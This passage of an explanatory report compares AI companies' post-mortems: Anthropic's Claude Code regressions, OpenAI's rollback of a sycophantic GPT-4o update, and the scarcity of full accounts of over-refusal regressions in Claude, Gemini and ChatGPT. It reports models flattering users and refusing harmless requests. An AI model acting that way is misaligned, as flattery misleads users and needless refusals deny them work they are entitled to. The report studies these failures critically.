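The third fault came from an instruction to give shorter replies, which Anthropic added with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it.

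The faults affected different groups of users at different times. Together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Stricter filters combined with a faulty instruction could easily look the same. Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted examples that it could reproduce.

The company promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt. It also said it would keep testing the effect of individual lines of the prompt. For changes that might reduce quality, it promised longer trial periods and gradual releases.

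### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI found its fault much sooner. It watched usage and feedback for two days after the April 2025 release and decided by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. On Tuesday 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman said the old version was back for all free users and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

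OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

In the longer account, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

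Before the release, the update did well on standard tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. Afterwards, it promised to add such a test and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics were good. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

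These tests could miss over-refusal for similar reasons. OpenAI wrote that the safety tests a model had to pass before launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and a model that refuses too much would do well on those. Small user trials wouldn't help much if the new refusals affected only nurses or trauma survivors. OpenAI's list of the kinds of behaviour that could now block a launch included hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, but not over-refusal.

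Anthropic's promise to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt is more directly relevant, since a faulty instruction can cause refusals. But the tests would have to include enough harmless files to catch something like the malware reminder. The promise also covered only Claude Code, while the reminder caused problems in Managed Agents too.

### Accounts of over-refusal

No company has published an equally full account of an over-refusal regression in any of these cases. A comparable account would include the date and cause of the change, why tests missed it, when it was fixed and which tests the company planned to add.

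Anthropic's August explanation of the Fable 5 biology block comes closest to a postmortem. In it, Anthropic gave its reasons for the block and described how it retrained the classifier. But the company was explaining a decision rather than investigating a fault, so it didn't need to ask why its tests had missed anything. It didn't say how many harmless requests the block had stopped, or promise to measure false positives before the next launch.

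When Google explained the problem with Gemini's pictures of people, it did not say when the model had become too cautious. OpenAI explained the David Mayer block without giving its cause. After the Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect, Google eventually told developers that it would consider their feedback on dated model names, but it did not explain why the new version refused survivors' accounts.

Anthropic could have disclosed more in its April 2026 post-mortem. Published a week after the release of Opus 4.7, it discussed Claude Code's instructions in detail but did not mention the malware reminder or the new cybersecurity classifier's false positives. Even a date for each product's fix would have helped explain why the reminder was still causing refusals in Managed Agents later that month.
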